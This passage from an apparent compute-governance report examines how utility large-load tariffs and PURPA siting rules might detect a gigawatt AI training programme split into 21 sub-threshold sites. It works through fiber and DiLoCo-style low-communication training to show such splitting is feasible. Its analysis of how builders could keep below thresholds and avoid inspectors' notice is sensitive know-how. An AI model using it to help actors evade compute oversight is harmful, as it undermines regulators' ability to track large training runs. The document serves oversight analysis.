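Whited and colleagues, of the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics, recommend aggregation for the same reason in their June 2026 guide. Without it, they warn, a customer could divide its load among several accounts to avoid a large-load tariff. Their explanation refers to "affiliated or co-located facilities", which would include related sites in different places. Their recommendation is narrower, covering only loads that are both co-located and operated under a single entity. If New Mexico adopted that wording, the rule would not apply to the 21 separate sites, and unlike Florida's rule, it might also miss unrelated tenants in one building. I&M's rule, which the guide uses as an example, is broader than the recommendation.

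Florida's decision not to add together loads at separate locations makes sense if cost is the only concern. The legislature found that uniquely large loads at a single location expose other customers to disproportionate risk. A 49 MW site in Miami and another in Pensacola need different substations, and each can pose an ordinary risk to its utility. But someone looking for a large AI training programme cares about the combined computing capacity, which does not depend on whether the sites share electrical equipment.

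A rule about one utility's costs also doesn't need to count load outside that utility's territory. American Electric Power owns both I&M and AEP Ohio, yet neither company's tariff counts load in the other's territory. If every utility in the country adopted I&M's terms and applied them to all related sites, the 21 sites would be certain to cross 150 MW at some utility only if they were spread over six utilities or fewer, because at least one utility would then serve four or more of them. With Consumers Energy's terms, the limit is ten utilities. Even then, the utility applying the rule might see a group of 147 or 196 MW and be unable to tell that it belonged to a gigawatt programme.

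To add loads together within its territory, a utility has to know who owns the sites. Developers often hold each project in a separate company for ordinary financial reasons, and "the same entity" in Consumers Energy's tariff may not cover 21 companies with one parent. I&M can consider a common parent or common control, and AEP Ohio includes affiliates, but both still have to find out about the relationship. Collateral requirements can help, because both utilities accept a guarantee from a customer's parent, which puts the parent's name in the utility's file. AEP Ohio can require collateral for a single 49 MW site, so it may learn the parent's name with the first contract, but I&M's large-load collateral requirement applies only after I&M has decided that the customer is large.

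Utilities also have little reason to investigate further once they are confident of being paid. I&M may choose which premises to add together, and it could reasonably leave out a distant site that creates no extra financial risk. Its total can also include an owner's warehouses and factories, because the threshold is set in megawatts regardless of what the power is used for. An inspector could therefore use a large total to decide where to look, but not to work out how much AI computing the owner has.

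In Michigan, aggregation brings a state regulator into the process. According to the National Law Review's *MPSC Approves Consumers Energy Tariff for Large Data Centers* (2025), Consumers Energy must file an application with the commission before each large load customer takes service, to show that other customers are not paying that customer's costs. Three commonly owned 49 MW sites would trigger this filing, but if there were only two, the records would stay with the utility.

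### The 80 MW limit on small power plants

American regulators have dealt with the same problem for longer on the supply side. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) generally requires utilities to buy power from "qualifying facilities" at the price they would otherwise have paid to produce or buy it. Small power producers, mostly renewable projects, can qualify only if they are no larger than 80 MW. Generating equipment counts toward the same 80 MW if it uses the same type of resource, belongs to the same owner or its affiliates, and is at the same site, as Whites (2017) explains in *FERC Staff Questions Wind Farms on Calculation of PURPA's One-Mile Rule*. Congress left FERC to define "site."

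FERC originally treated equipment as being at the same site only if it was within one mile. A developer with a 160 MW wind project could therefore qualify by building two 80 MW facilities more than a mile apart, and utilities complained that developers were spacing out single projects for this purpose.

FERC applied the one-mile rule firmly in a dispute it decided in 2012. A landowner had challenged two wind facilities that shared a substation but had more than a mile between their generating equipment. FERC refused to hold an evidentiary hearing. According to Stoel Rives' *Energy Law Alert*, it ruled that the mile was a safe harbor on which the developer could rely, not a presumption that an opponent could rebut with evidence. A hearing would have delayed the project substantially, as North American Windpower noted in *FERC Confirms 'One-Mile Rule' For Wind Energy Generating Facilities*.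 The rule's advantage was that developers and their lenders could tell from a map, before building anything, whether two facilities would count as one. But signs of a single project, such as the shared substation, made no difference. Measuring the distance could also cause disagreement, and in 2017 FERC's staff questioned wind farms about how they had calculated it.

In Order 872, FERC (2020) replaced the single line with three zones. Norton Rose Fulbright's *PURPA overhauled* sets out how they work for affiliated facilities that use the same resource:

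- Facilities within one mile of each other are at the same site.
- Facilities more than one mile but less than ten miles apart are presumably at separate sites, but an opponent can present evidence that they are one.
- Facilities ten miles or more apart are at separate sites, and nobody can challenge this.

The evidence for the middle zone includes shared infrastructure, land access and grid connection agreements. It also includes common ownership or maintenance, sales to the same utility, construction by the same company within 12 months, and joint contracts for engineering or equipment. A developer who expects a challenge can present its defense in advance, according to Taft's *Revision of PURPA Regulations in FERC Order 872*. With this evidence, FERC can recognize a divided project that the one-mile rule would have allowed, but a developer can no longer tell the outcome from the distance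 alone.

Opponents of the change took FERC to court. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Petitioners' Opening Brief* argued that the new definition conflicted with the plain meaning of "site" in the statute and that the ten-mile rule was arbitrary. The *Petitioners' Reply Brief* (2022) added that FERC had applied the rule retroactively and dismissed the interests of developers who had relied on the one-mile rule. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states left the new distances in force but found that FERC should have prepared an environmental assessment.

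These distances would work poorly for AI computing. Parts of a wind farm usually share cables and a substation, so moving them ten miles apart adds cost and makes them less of a single project. Data centers can exchange data over much longer distances, and under a ten-mile rule all 21 sites in the example could conclusively count as separate. FERC's list of evidence is more useful, because common ownership, joint equipment contracts and construction at about the same time can show that sites are linked at any distance.

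PURPA also makes it easier to learn about related plants. It gives small plants a benefit, and the owner generally has to certify that its plant qualifies. FERC revised the certification form along with the distance rules, and its *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements* (2020) sorts plants by their distance from an affiliated facility when estimating the paperwork. An owner who wants the benefit therefore has to disclose related plants nearby. A data center below a large-load threshold avoids a duty without having to claim a benefit, so it has no comparable form to file. A utility could still require every applicant for a connection to list the other sites its affiliates have requested, including those outside the utility's territory. The large-load terms in Florida, Indiana, Michigan and Ohio do not require this.

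## Training across sites over dedicated fiber

If the 21 sites are served by different utilities, no single utility has the total on file, but the sites form one training programme only if their computers can work on the same model. With ordinary data parallelism, they have to exchange roughly a whole model's worth of numbers every few seconds, and the public internet is much too slow for that. Epoch AI calculates that a business connection of 10 gigabits per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds (ms) could synchronize a model of at most 560 million parameters in about a second, while Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters. Companies that train across sites therefore reserve fiber-optic lines. How much fiber they need depends on the size of the model, the length of a training step and the distance around the sites.

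### One training step

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. At the start of each training step, every site holds an identical copy of them all. The coordinator takes a batch of training data, measured in tokens (short pieces of text), and divides it among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity. Each site runs its share through the model, measures the errors and computes a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter, showing which way and how strongly to change it. The sites then add their gradients together, and each applies the combined result to its own copy, so all the copies match again before the next step.

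Apart from small rounding differences, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch, so distance slows training without making the model worse. The delay can be large because every site has to wait for the slowest one. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a bottleneck anywhere leaves the rest of the chips idle.

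The chips within a site also divide the model, sometimes splitting a single multiplication among them. NVIDIA advises keeping most of these ways of dividing the model inside one data center because they exchange data too often for long links. Between sites, it favors data parallelism and pipeline parallelism. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next site. Those results are usually much smaller than a full gradient. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) cites a study in which pipeline parallelism trained faster than data parallelism across regions. However, a site in a pipeline has to wait for the one before it, and losing any site stops the pipeline. With data parallelism, the remaining sites can continue because each holds a complete copy of the model.

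### How long an exchange takes

The time for one exchange has two parts:

synchronization time = propagation delay + (data per link ÷ bandwidth)

The propagation delay is the time light takes to travel through the fiber. Light moves through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 5 microseconds per kilometer, and more bandwidth does not shorten this delay. The switches at each site add about 28 microseconds, which is negligible for a few dozen sites. The second part of the total delay is the time needed to put all the bits onto the line, which a builder can shorten by buying more bandwidth.

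The amount of data per link depends on how the sites combine their gradients. If 20 sites sent theirs to a central site, it would have to receive 20 full gradients and send out 20 copies of the result. Epoch AI's design avoids this with a ring all-reduce, in which each site links only to its two neighbors.

The 21 sites in the ring cut the gradient into 21 equal pieces and assign each piece to a different collecting site. Partial sums of a piece travel toward its collecting site from both directions, and each site adds its own numbers before passing the sum on. After ten hops, the collecting site has the total, which then travels back around the ring in another ten hops. All 21 pieces move at the same time, so every link is busy throughout.

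Each link therefore carries 20/21 of the gradient in each direction. For M sites and a model of N parameters with 16-bit gradients, the amount is (M − 1)/M × N × 16 bits. This approaches one full gradient as the number of sites grows, but never exceeds it. Going from 5 sites to 50 requires only slightly more bandwidth on each link, although it adds links and may lengthen the ring.

### Why the time is limited

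A builder could make exchanges less frequent by processing more data in each step. This works only up to the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but once the gradient is accurate enough, the extra data would be more useful in another step.

The critical batch size therefore determines how many steps a run needs, and the planned length of the run determines how long each step can take:

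- number of steps = training tokens ÷ critical batch size
- time per step = length of the run ÷ number of steps

Epoch AI relies on 2025 work by Bergsma and colleagues, which suggests that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. For 2,000 trillion tokens, this gives a batch of 1.1 billion tokens and about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the cluster has to complete a step every 4.8 seconds, which Epoch AI rounds to 5. If the exchange between sites may add no more than 5% to the computing time, it has to finish within 250 ms.

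### Epoch AI's 10 GW network

The design places data centers beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia. Each plant has roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The largest, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could over a year because it runs mainly during peak demand. A 4,800 km fiber ring connects the sites.

Epoch AI considers a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token. Models that use only some of their parameters at a time, called mixtures of experts, need less computation. But the sites still have to synchronize all 72 trillion parameters, and at 16 bits each, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (1,150 trillion bits).

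The links run at 6 petabits per second (Pbps) in each direction, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. They transmit the gradient in about 190 ms, and propagation takes another 24 ms. Epoch AI estimates that the whole exchange takes about 220 ms, within the 250 ms limit. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The computers could also send data fast enough to fill these links, since the smallest site would have about 1,530 racks with a combined external bandwidth of 44 Pbps.

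The estimated cost of the network is about $410 million:

- Laying the cable underground costs about $53,000 per kilometer. The fiber itself, 120 pairs in each cable, adds about $6,700 per kilometer. Over 4,800 km, the two come to roughly $290 million.
- Each site needs about 240 network switches at around $20,000 apiece, or $120 million for all 23 sites.

This is less than 1% of Epoch AI's $90 billion estimate for building the data centers. The racks would cost another $150 billion.

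Some of Epoch AI's assumptions make the task harder than it would be in practice. The sites could begin exchanging gradients for the model's last layers while still computing those for the earlier ones, so part of the exchange would add no time. Epoch AI also assumes that the whole run is pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, but developers would use much of this computing for work that is easier to divide.

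The critical batch size is the weakest assumption in the time estimate. The figure of 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation to a dataset more than 60 times as large as the roughly 30 trillion tokens used for Llama 4 Behemoth. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. Because it also used far less data, its smaller batches do not contradict the square-root rule, but the estimate goes far beyond experience. If 63 million tokens were the limit here too, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and a 220 ms exchange that did not overlap with computation would nearly double the length of the run.

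The cost estimate has a bigger gap. It covers trenching, fiber and switches, but leaves out the optical transceivers that convert between electrical signals and light at each end of a link. A 6 Pbps link needs about 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, with a transceiver at both ends of each, so the 23 links would need about 350,000 transceivers. At $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, which is more than eight times the cost of the rest of the network but only about 1.5% of the combined cost of the buildings and racks.

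Epoch AI's estimate for amplifiers, which strengthen the light on long routes, also looks low. It is $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or $2.4 to $4.8 million for the ring, and is not included in the total. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) says that links longer than 150 km need intermediate amplifier sites, which would be "quite large" because of the number of fiber pairs. The links in Epoch AI's ring average 209 km. With one amplifier site per link, the estimate allows at most about $1,700 per fiber pair at each site, including the building and its power supply. But even 100 times the estimate would add less than $500 million.

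*GeoPipe* (2025), which proposes a system for training across data centers, calls dedicated networks impractical because they are expensive and much of their bandwidth would go unused. This objection is reasonable for an operator that trains across sites occasionally and can share a regional network. It is weaker for a builder that is spending tens of billions of dollars on sites for one training programme and would use the links every few seconds for months.

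### The 1 GW programme on a 2,000 km ring

Suppose the 21 sites of 49 MW train a model with 1 trillion parameters, take a step every 5 seconds and share a fiber ring 2,000 km long. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 16 terabits (Tb). Each link carries 20/21 of that in each direction, which is close to 16 Tb. At 5 microseconds per km, a signal takes 10 ms to travel around the ring.

If the exchange has to finish within 0.25 seconds, 0.24 seconds remain for transmission. Sending 16 terabits in that time requires about 67 terabits per second (Tbps). Meta's current equipment sends 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second over one pair of fibers, or 51.2 Tbps, so two pairs would be enough. With only one, the exchange would take about 0.32 seconds and lengthen training by up to 6.5% instead of 5%.

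The requirement falls much further if the sites can exchange gradients while they compute. If the transfer could use the full 5-second step, it would need 3.2 Tbps, or 4 of the 64 channels on one fiber pair. Synchronous training can approach this limit but not reach it, because the last gradients are ready only at the end of a step and the next step needs the updated parameters. If the transfer used half of each step, it would need 6.4 Tbps, or 8 channels.

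However, a trillion parameters is modest for a programme with this much computing. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If all the parameters are active, the 21 sites can process about 470 million tokens in 5 seconds and about 800 trillion in 100 days. The critical batch size for that much data is about 700 million tokens under the square-root rule, so 5-second steps are feasible. But a developer might prefer a larger model and less data. Epoch AI's 10 GW run uses about ten times as much computing to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The computing needed rises with the square of the model's size when data grows in proportion, so a 1 GW model with the same ratio of data to parameters would have 72 ÷ √10, or about 23 trillion parameters.

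| | Epoch AI's 10 GW design | 1 GW, 1 trillion parameters | 1 GW, 23 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 23 | 21 | 21 |
| Ring length | 4,800 km | 2,000 km | 2,000 km |
| Average link | 209 km | 95 km | 95 km |
| Data per link, each way, per step | 1,150 Tb | 16 Tb | 370 Tb |
| Propagation delay | 24 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Bandwidth without overlap | 6,000 Tbps | 67 Tbps | 1,500 Tbps |
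| Fiber pairs | 120 | 2 | 30 |

At Epoch AI's price per kilometer, digging 2,000 km of new trenches would cost about $107 million. The two-pair network would need about 3,500 transceivers, which would add $35 million at $10,000 each. The total is roughly half a percent of the about $25 billion that the buildings and racks would cost at Epoch AI's prices.

The builder might not have to dig all those trenches. Meta says it usually has to lay new fiber because its projects need so much, but two spare pairs are much easier to find in existing cables. Microsoft built part of its AI network from fiber it had acquired years earlier. A 23-trillion-parameter model would probably require more construction, since 30 spare pairs along the whole route would be much harder to find.

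Distance itself barely restricts where the sites can go. The average link of 95 km (59 miles) would put neighboring sites well outside New York's proposed two-mile limit but is short enough to need no amplifier sites along the way. A 10,000 km ring, reaching across much of the country, would add 40 ms to each exchange, less than 1% of a 5-second step. However, new trenches for the ring would cost over $500 million, and its links would need amplifiers.

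### Tests over long distances

These calculations assume that long links deliver their full bandwidth and never fail. Companies have tested training over real links, and NVIDIA published the most direct comparison. It trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in a Chicago data center, then repeated the training with the chips split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split cluster reached more than 96% of the single-site speed, and the chips' useful work fell from 51% to 49% of their full speed.

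NVIDIA's software uses a hierarchical all-reduce to limit traffic on the long link. The chips in each data center first add their gradients together, so that each holds the local total for a different part of the model. The two data centers then exchange these totals, and each distributes the results among its own chips. The software also sends the data in small chunks while the chips are computing. A round trip to Ashburn took 21 ms, about twice what 1,000 km of fiber would imply, presumably because the cable does not follow a straight line and the equipment adds delay. Doubling the 10 ms in the 1 GW example would make little difference. NVIDIA, which sells both the chips and the networking equipment, did not publish the link's bandwidth, so its result does not show how much fiber such a run needs.

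According to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*, the state-owned operator trained a 177-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips over a 500 km fiber loop between Tianjin and Beijing. The company reports 97–99% of the performance of a single data center. The long link carried 3.2 Tbps, 1/32 of the bandwidth on the computing side. A 16-bit gradient for a model of this size would take about 0.9 seconds to cross such a link, so to reach the reported performance, either most of the exchange overlapped with computation or the steps were long.

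China Telecom reports performance above 95% in an earlier test with a 175-billion-parameter model and 120 km of fiber. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster* reports that losing one 800-gigabit channel could reduce efficiency by more than 40%, and that a break in the link of more than 100 ms could stop training. China Telecom therefore uses backup routes that restore the connection within 50 ms.

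Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues report a similar result in a July 2026 journal article, *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*. They used 1,024 chips in two data centers 120 km apart and limited the loss from the long link to 3%. They work for China Telecom and Huawei, so the article is a more formal account of the same companies' work, not an independent check.

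| Test | Chips | Fiber path or distance | Performance compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 340 billion parameters | 3,072 | About 1,000 km | Over 96% |
| China Telecom, 177 billion parameters | 1,024 | 500 km loop | 97–99% |
| China Telecom, 175 billion parameters | 1,024 | 120 km | Over 95% |
| Lei and colleagues | 1,024 | 120 km | About 97% |

Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* relays a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* about an optical network linking computing centers in 40 cities. The project's director told the newspaper that the network reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single center. Without details of the model, the number of chips or the sites that took part, the figure is weak evidence of how well a large model could be trained in 40 places at once.

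The measured losses of 1–5% are close to Epoch AI's 5% allowance, but the tests used only two sites or a fiber loop, and less than 1% as many chips as the 378,000 in the 1 GW programme. A small cluster also takes longer to process a given batch, which leaves more time to exchange gradients. With many more chips and the same batch size, the computation takes less time but the gradient stays the same size.

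Good results also depend on having enough bandwidth. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* reports that severe bottlenecks between regions can make training up to 24 times slower than on a fast local network. Dedicated fiber can also fall short of its nominal speed. *MatchRDMA* (2026) explains that a common method of moving data directly between two machines' memories slows down over long distances because the sender has to wait for acknowledgments. On a 95 km link, that wait is about 1 ms. At 67 Tbps, the sender would have about 8 gigabytes in transit by then, and the equipment at each end has to handle that much data without losing any.

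China Telecom's failure tests show the risk of buying only the minimum capacity. If the 1 GW programme used only 3.2 Tbps per link, losing one of the four channels would lengthen the exchange from 5 seconds to 6.7 and slow all 21 sites by a quarter. A 67 Tbps link has 84 channels, so losing one would hardly affect it.

### Google's production runs

Google has trained its most advanced models across data centers since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023), the company's technical report on the first Gemini models, describes how Google trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on groups of 4,096 chips in several data centers. Google divided the model within each group and used synchronous data parallelism between groups. The run spent 97% of its time computing useful new steps, compared with 85% for the company's earlier large runs.

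*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement with groups of 8,960 newer chips. The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run, and the paper attributes the other 6.6% to hardware failures and the reorganization that followed them. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks made while debugging the model, so new steps took up about 89% of the run, although Google may not have counted such repeats in the earlier figure.

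Neither percentage measures the effect of distance, because Google did not publish a matching run at a single site. The data centers may also have been close together. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 trained in two to four neighboring buildings with a total demand of 20 to 200 MW. Its central estimate of 40 MW is less than the demand of one site in the 1 GW example. Kryś and colleagues point to a more widely spaced group of Google data centers in Iowa and Nebraska, which spans about 100 km, roughly the length of one link in the 2,000 km ring.

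Google's handling of failures is more informative for a programme with many sites. Hardware failed several times an hour during the Gemini 2.5 run. Earlier software would have waited ten minutes or more for replacement machines, but the new system continued with fewer chips after a pause of tens of seconds and kept about 97% of its speed during repairs. If the same approach worked for whole sites, losing one of the 21 would reduce computing capacity by about 5% instead of stopping the run. The remaining sites would need a path around the missing one, which a ring provides only if the fiber can bypass the missing site's equipment.

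### Networks for gigawatt clusters

Microsoft has linked two much larger sites, known as Fairwater, in Wisconsin and Atlanta. They are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft claims the combined sites can finish training jobs in weeks instead of months, but it has not published an efficiency figure for a run that used both. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company added more than 120,000 fiber miles in the United States in a year. A fiber mile is normally one mile of a single strand, and a cable holds many strands, so the cable routes are much shorter than that total.

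In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, describes a one-petabit-per-second network between neighboring Fairwater buildings and a separate long-distance network to Wisconsin. Nadella, the company's chief executive, says a single training job can use all the sites together, but he also expects them to do other work. Microsoft says it builds so far apart because of the availability of land and power. It is not trying to keep the sites small, and Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site already has 369 MW of computing equipment and will reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

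Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio, which Meta (2026) expects to reach 1 GW by the end of 2026, is closer in total size to the example. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes several data center buildings within one region and a network designed for 16 to 48 Pbps between each pair of connected regions. That is about 240 to 720 times the 67 Tbps that the trillion-parameter model needs. Meta also looks for new sites as close as possible to its existing ones because delays between them currently reduce the cluster's performance.

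The difference arises partly because Meta wants chips in different buildings to work almost as if they shared one data center, whatever the job, while the 67 Tbps figure is for a single model using data parallelism alone. A builder who accepts that restriction could run a 1 GW programme over a few fiber pairs, so an inspector could not rely on finding cables on the scale of Meta's.

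## Training across sites over slower links

The 1 GW programme needs about 67 Tbps between neighboring sites only because the sites exchange a full gradient every 5 seconds. With low-communication training, they synchronize rarely or send compressed updates, and a link hundreds of times slower can be enough. But the result is no longer the same as training at one site. Chips can lose time waiting for the network, and each FLOP may improve the model less than it would have in a single data center.

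The best-studied method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023 and have since extended.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo places one optimizer inside another. An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the model's parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure for M copies of the model, known as replicas, that synchronize every H steps. If each site in the example holds one replica, M is 21. A round goes as follows:

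1. All replicas start with the same parameters.
2. Each replica takes H local steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary inner optimizer such as AdamW. The sites exchange nothing during this time.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is its outer gradient, which has one number for every parameter and is therefore as large as a normal gradient.
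4. The sites average their outer gradients, for example with the ring exchange described earlier.
5. An outer optimizer applies the average to the parameters from the start of the round, and every site continues from the result.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting this from 1.00 gives 0.92, the average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has been falling for several rounds falls further. In the original DiLoCo experiments, adding momentum produced much better models than plain averaging.

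The method's justification is mostly experimental. Charles and colleagues point out that the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual optimization theory does not fully apply.

### The 1 GW programme on a 100 Gbps link

A 16-bit update for the trillion-parameter model is about 16 terabits. If the links between the 21 sites carry only 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) in each direction, an eighth of one 800-gigabit channel, the exchange takes about 160 seconds. The 10 ms that light takes to travel around the ring is then negligible.

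If the sites synchronized after every 5-second step, their chips would sit idle 97% of the time. If they synchronize every 100 steps (H = 100), they compute for 500 seconds and then wait 160, so they are idle 24% of the time. A run that would take 100 days without the waiting takes 132. Rounding each value to 4 bits shortens the exchange to 40 seconds, which reduces the idle time to 7% and the run to 108 days.

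The remaining delay comes from making all the sites stop while they exchange the whole model. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, avoid this with three changes:

- They divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronize the fragments at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, the sites exchange one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The total traffic stays the same, but it no longer comes in one burst.
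- The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the combined version arrives, each site has changed its own copy further, so it averages the two.
- They send each value in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the size, which can represent only positive and negative powers of two. The sites still add the values together at 32 bits.

In a test that trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, data-parallel training exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes. Both models reached the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged about 400 times less data because it synchronized a hundredth as often and sent a quarter as many bits each time. Most of these experiments used only two replicas.

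Overlap has a limit because the combined fragment is out of date when it arrives. Douillard and colleagues found that the loss rose by less than 0.2% with delays of up to 10 steps, but they recommend no more than 5 because longer delays saved little more time. In the example, 5 steps take 25 seconds. If the sites exchanged the whole model at once, overlap could hide only 25 seconds of the 160-second transfer. If they divided it into 24 equal fragments, each would take 6.7 seconds at 16 bits or 1.7 seconds at 4 bits, well within the limit.

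Dividing the model also seems to keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce only the overlap, without dividing the model into fragments, at 1.5 billion parameters. With a 5-step delay, training broke down after about 900 steps at H = 100 and after about 500 at H = 30.

The table shows how much time the trillion-parameter run loses on a 100 Gbps link. The last column assumes that the sites spread the exchange evenly over the whole round.

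| Local steps (H) | Bits per value | Computing per round | Exchange | Time lost without overlap | Time lost with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 s | 160 s | 97% | 97% |
| 30 | 16 | 150 s | 160 s | 52% | 6% |
| 30 | 4 | 150 s | 40 s | 21% | None |
| 100 | 16 | 500 s | 160 s | 24% | None |
| 100 | 4 | 500 s | 40 s | 7% | None |

The 4-bit rows apply only if the running totals also travel around the ring at 4 bits. Rounding a total again at every hop could add errors that do not arise when a site compresses only its own update. If the totals needed 8 bits, the exchange would take 80 seconds, and overlapping it with computation could still avoid a delay.

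With H = 100, 4 bits and full overlap, the sites need an average of 8 Gbps. A 10 Gbps business connection would be just enough, although any interruption would delay the exchange. The 23-trillion-parameter model would need about 185 Gbps or a larger H, because its 4-bit exchange takes about 920 seconds at 100 Gbps, longer than the 500 seconds of computing.

### Letting sites fall behind

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo make every site wait for the slowest one, as data parallelism does, but less often. In April 2026, Google researchers removed this restriction in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026). Each group of machines, or learner, trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer can update a fragment with one learner's contribution, but it first waits up to about one step for more. It gives more weight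 to learners that have processed more data since the last update. A learner that fails can later copy the current model from another learner and rejoin.

The short wait mattered in a test with two types of Google chips running at different speeds. Waiting for all eight learners left 16% of the computing capacity unused. Accepting the first contribution immediately used all the capacity but lowered the average score on text tests from 54.4 to 51.4. The short wait also kept the chips fully busy, and the score was 55.3.

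The team also simulated hardware failures on very large clusters, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, a chip fails about every 26 seconds. At that size, eight learners kept 88% of the computing useful, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. The 378,000 chips in the 1 GW programme fall between the simulated sizes of 300,000 and 600,000 chips. At those sizes, data-parallel training kept 80% and 69% of the computing useful, and sixteen learners kept 98% and 96%. The team chose the failure rate arbitrarily, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. They suggest that even a builder with fast fiber could have a reason to synchronize loosely.

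In the team's experiments, the learners exchanged one of 24 fragments at every step, so each fragment synchronized once every 24 steps. At 16 bits, sending a fragment over the example's 100 Gbps links would take 6.7 seconds, longer than the 5-second step, but at 4 bits it would take 1.7 seconds. The team found that rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, while 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%, so simple rounding cannot go much below 4 bits.

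The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in the Midwest, South, Great Plains and West of the United States. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in a single data center, while data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls the comparison somewhat contrived because a company planning a large data-parallel run would reserve extra bandwidth, and the team had not.

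### How much learning is lost

Charles and colleagues measured the other kind of loss. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using data parallelism and using DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter and set H to 30. For every combination, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size, so poor settings should explain little of the difference. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, with up to four replicas.

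The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with data-parallel training on the same number of tokens.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

DiLoCo's results get worse with more replicas but improve with model size, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. Above that size, the evidence is less encouraging than the study's general conclusion that DiLoCo improves with scale. The fitted curves imply that four replicas should overtake data parallelism at a few billion parameters, but at 10 billion they were still slightly behind. The curves also imply that eight replicas should catch up at around 10 billion, but the researchers did not test eight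 replicas at that size.

Differences in loss this small still matter because loss falls slowly as computing grows. In the study's fit for data parallelism, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power of −0.095. Since computing rises with the square of the model's size, making up for a loss that is 1% too high takes about 23% more computing. By this measure, eight replicas need about 25% more computing at 2.4 billion parameters, and four replicas need about 6% more at 10 billion.

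Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same study to estimate that eight replicas need 1.5 times as much computing as one for the same result. This is higher than the 25% figure partly because the comparison is with single-replica DiLoCo, which did slightly better than data parallelism. If the factor keeps growing at the same rate, 21 replicas would need about 1.8 times as much computing. The 1,029 MW programme would then produce a model about as good as a single 570 MW site could. Starting from the 25% figure instead gives a factor of 1.4, equivalent to a single site of about 740 MW. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the eight replicas tested.

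The number of local steps, H, has a smaller effect. Charles and colleagues varied H from 1 to 300 and found that H = 1 gave the worst results, presumably because the outer optimizer then acts on the noise of single steps. Above that, the loss rose with H, but more slowly for larger models. Douillard and colleagues saw the same pattern: at H = 100, Streaming DiLoCo was slightly worse than data parallelism for small models, but its loss fell faster than data parallelism's as the models grew. According to Epoch AI, the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 local steps with only a small reduction in performance. A builder with slow links can therefore raise H with only a modest increase in loss, whereas the number of sites usually depends on land and power.

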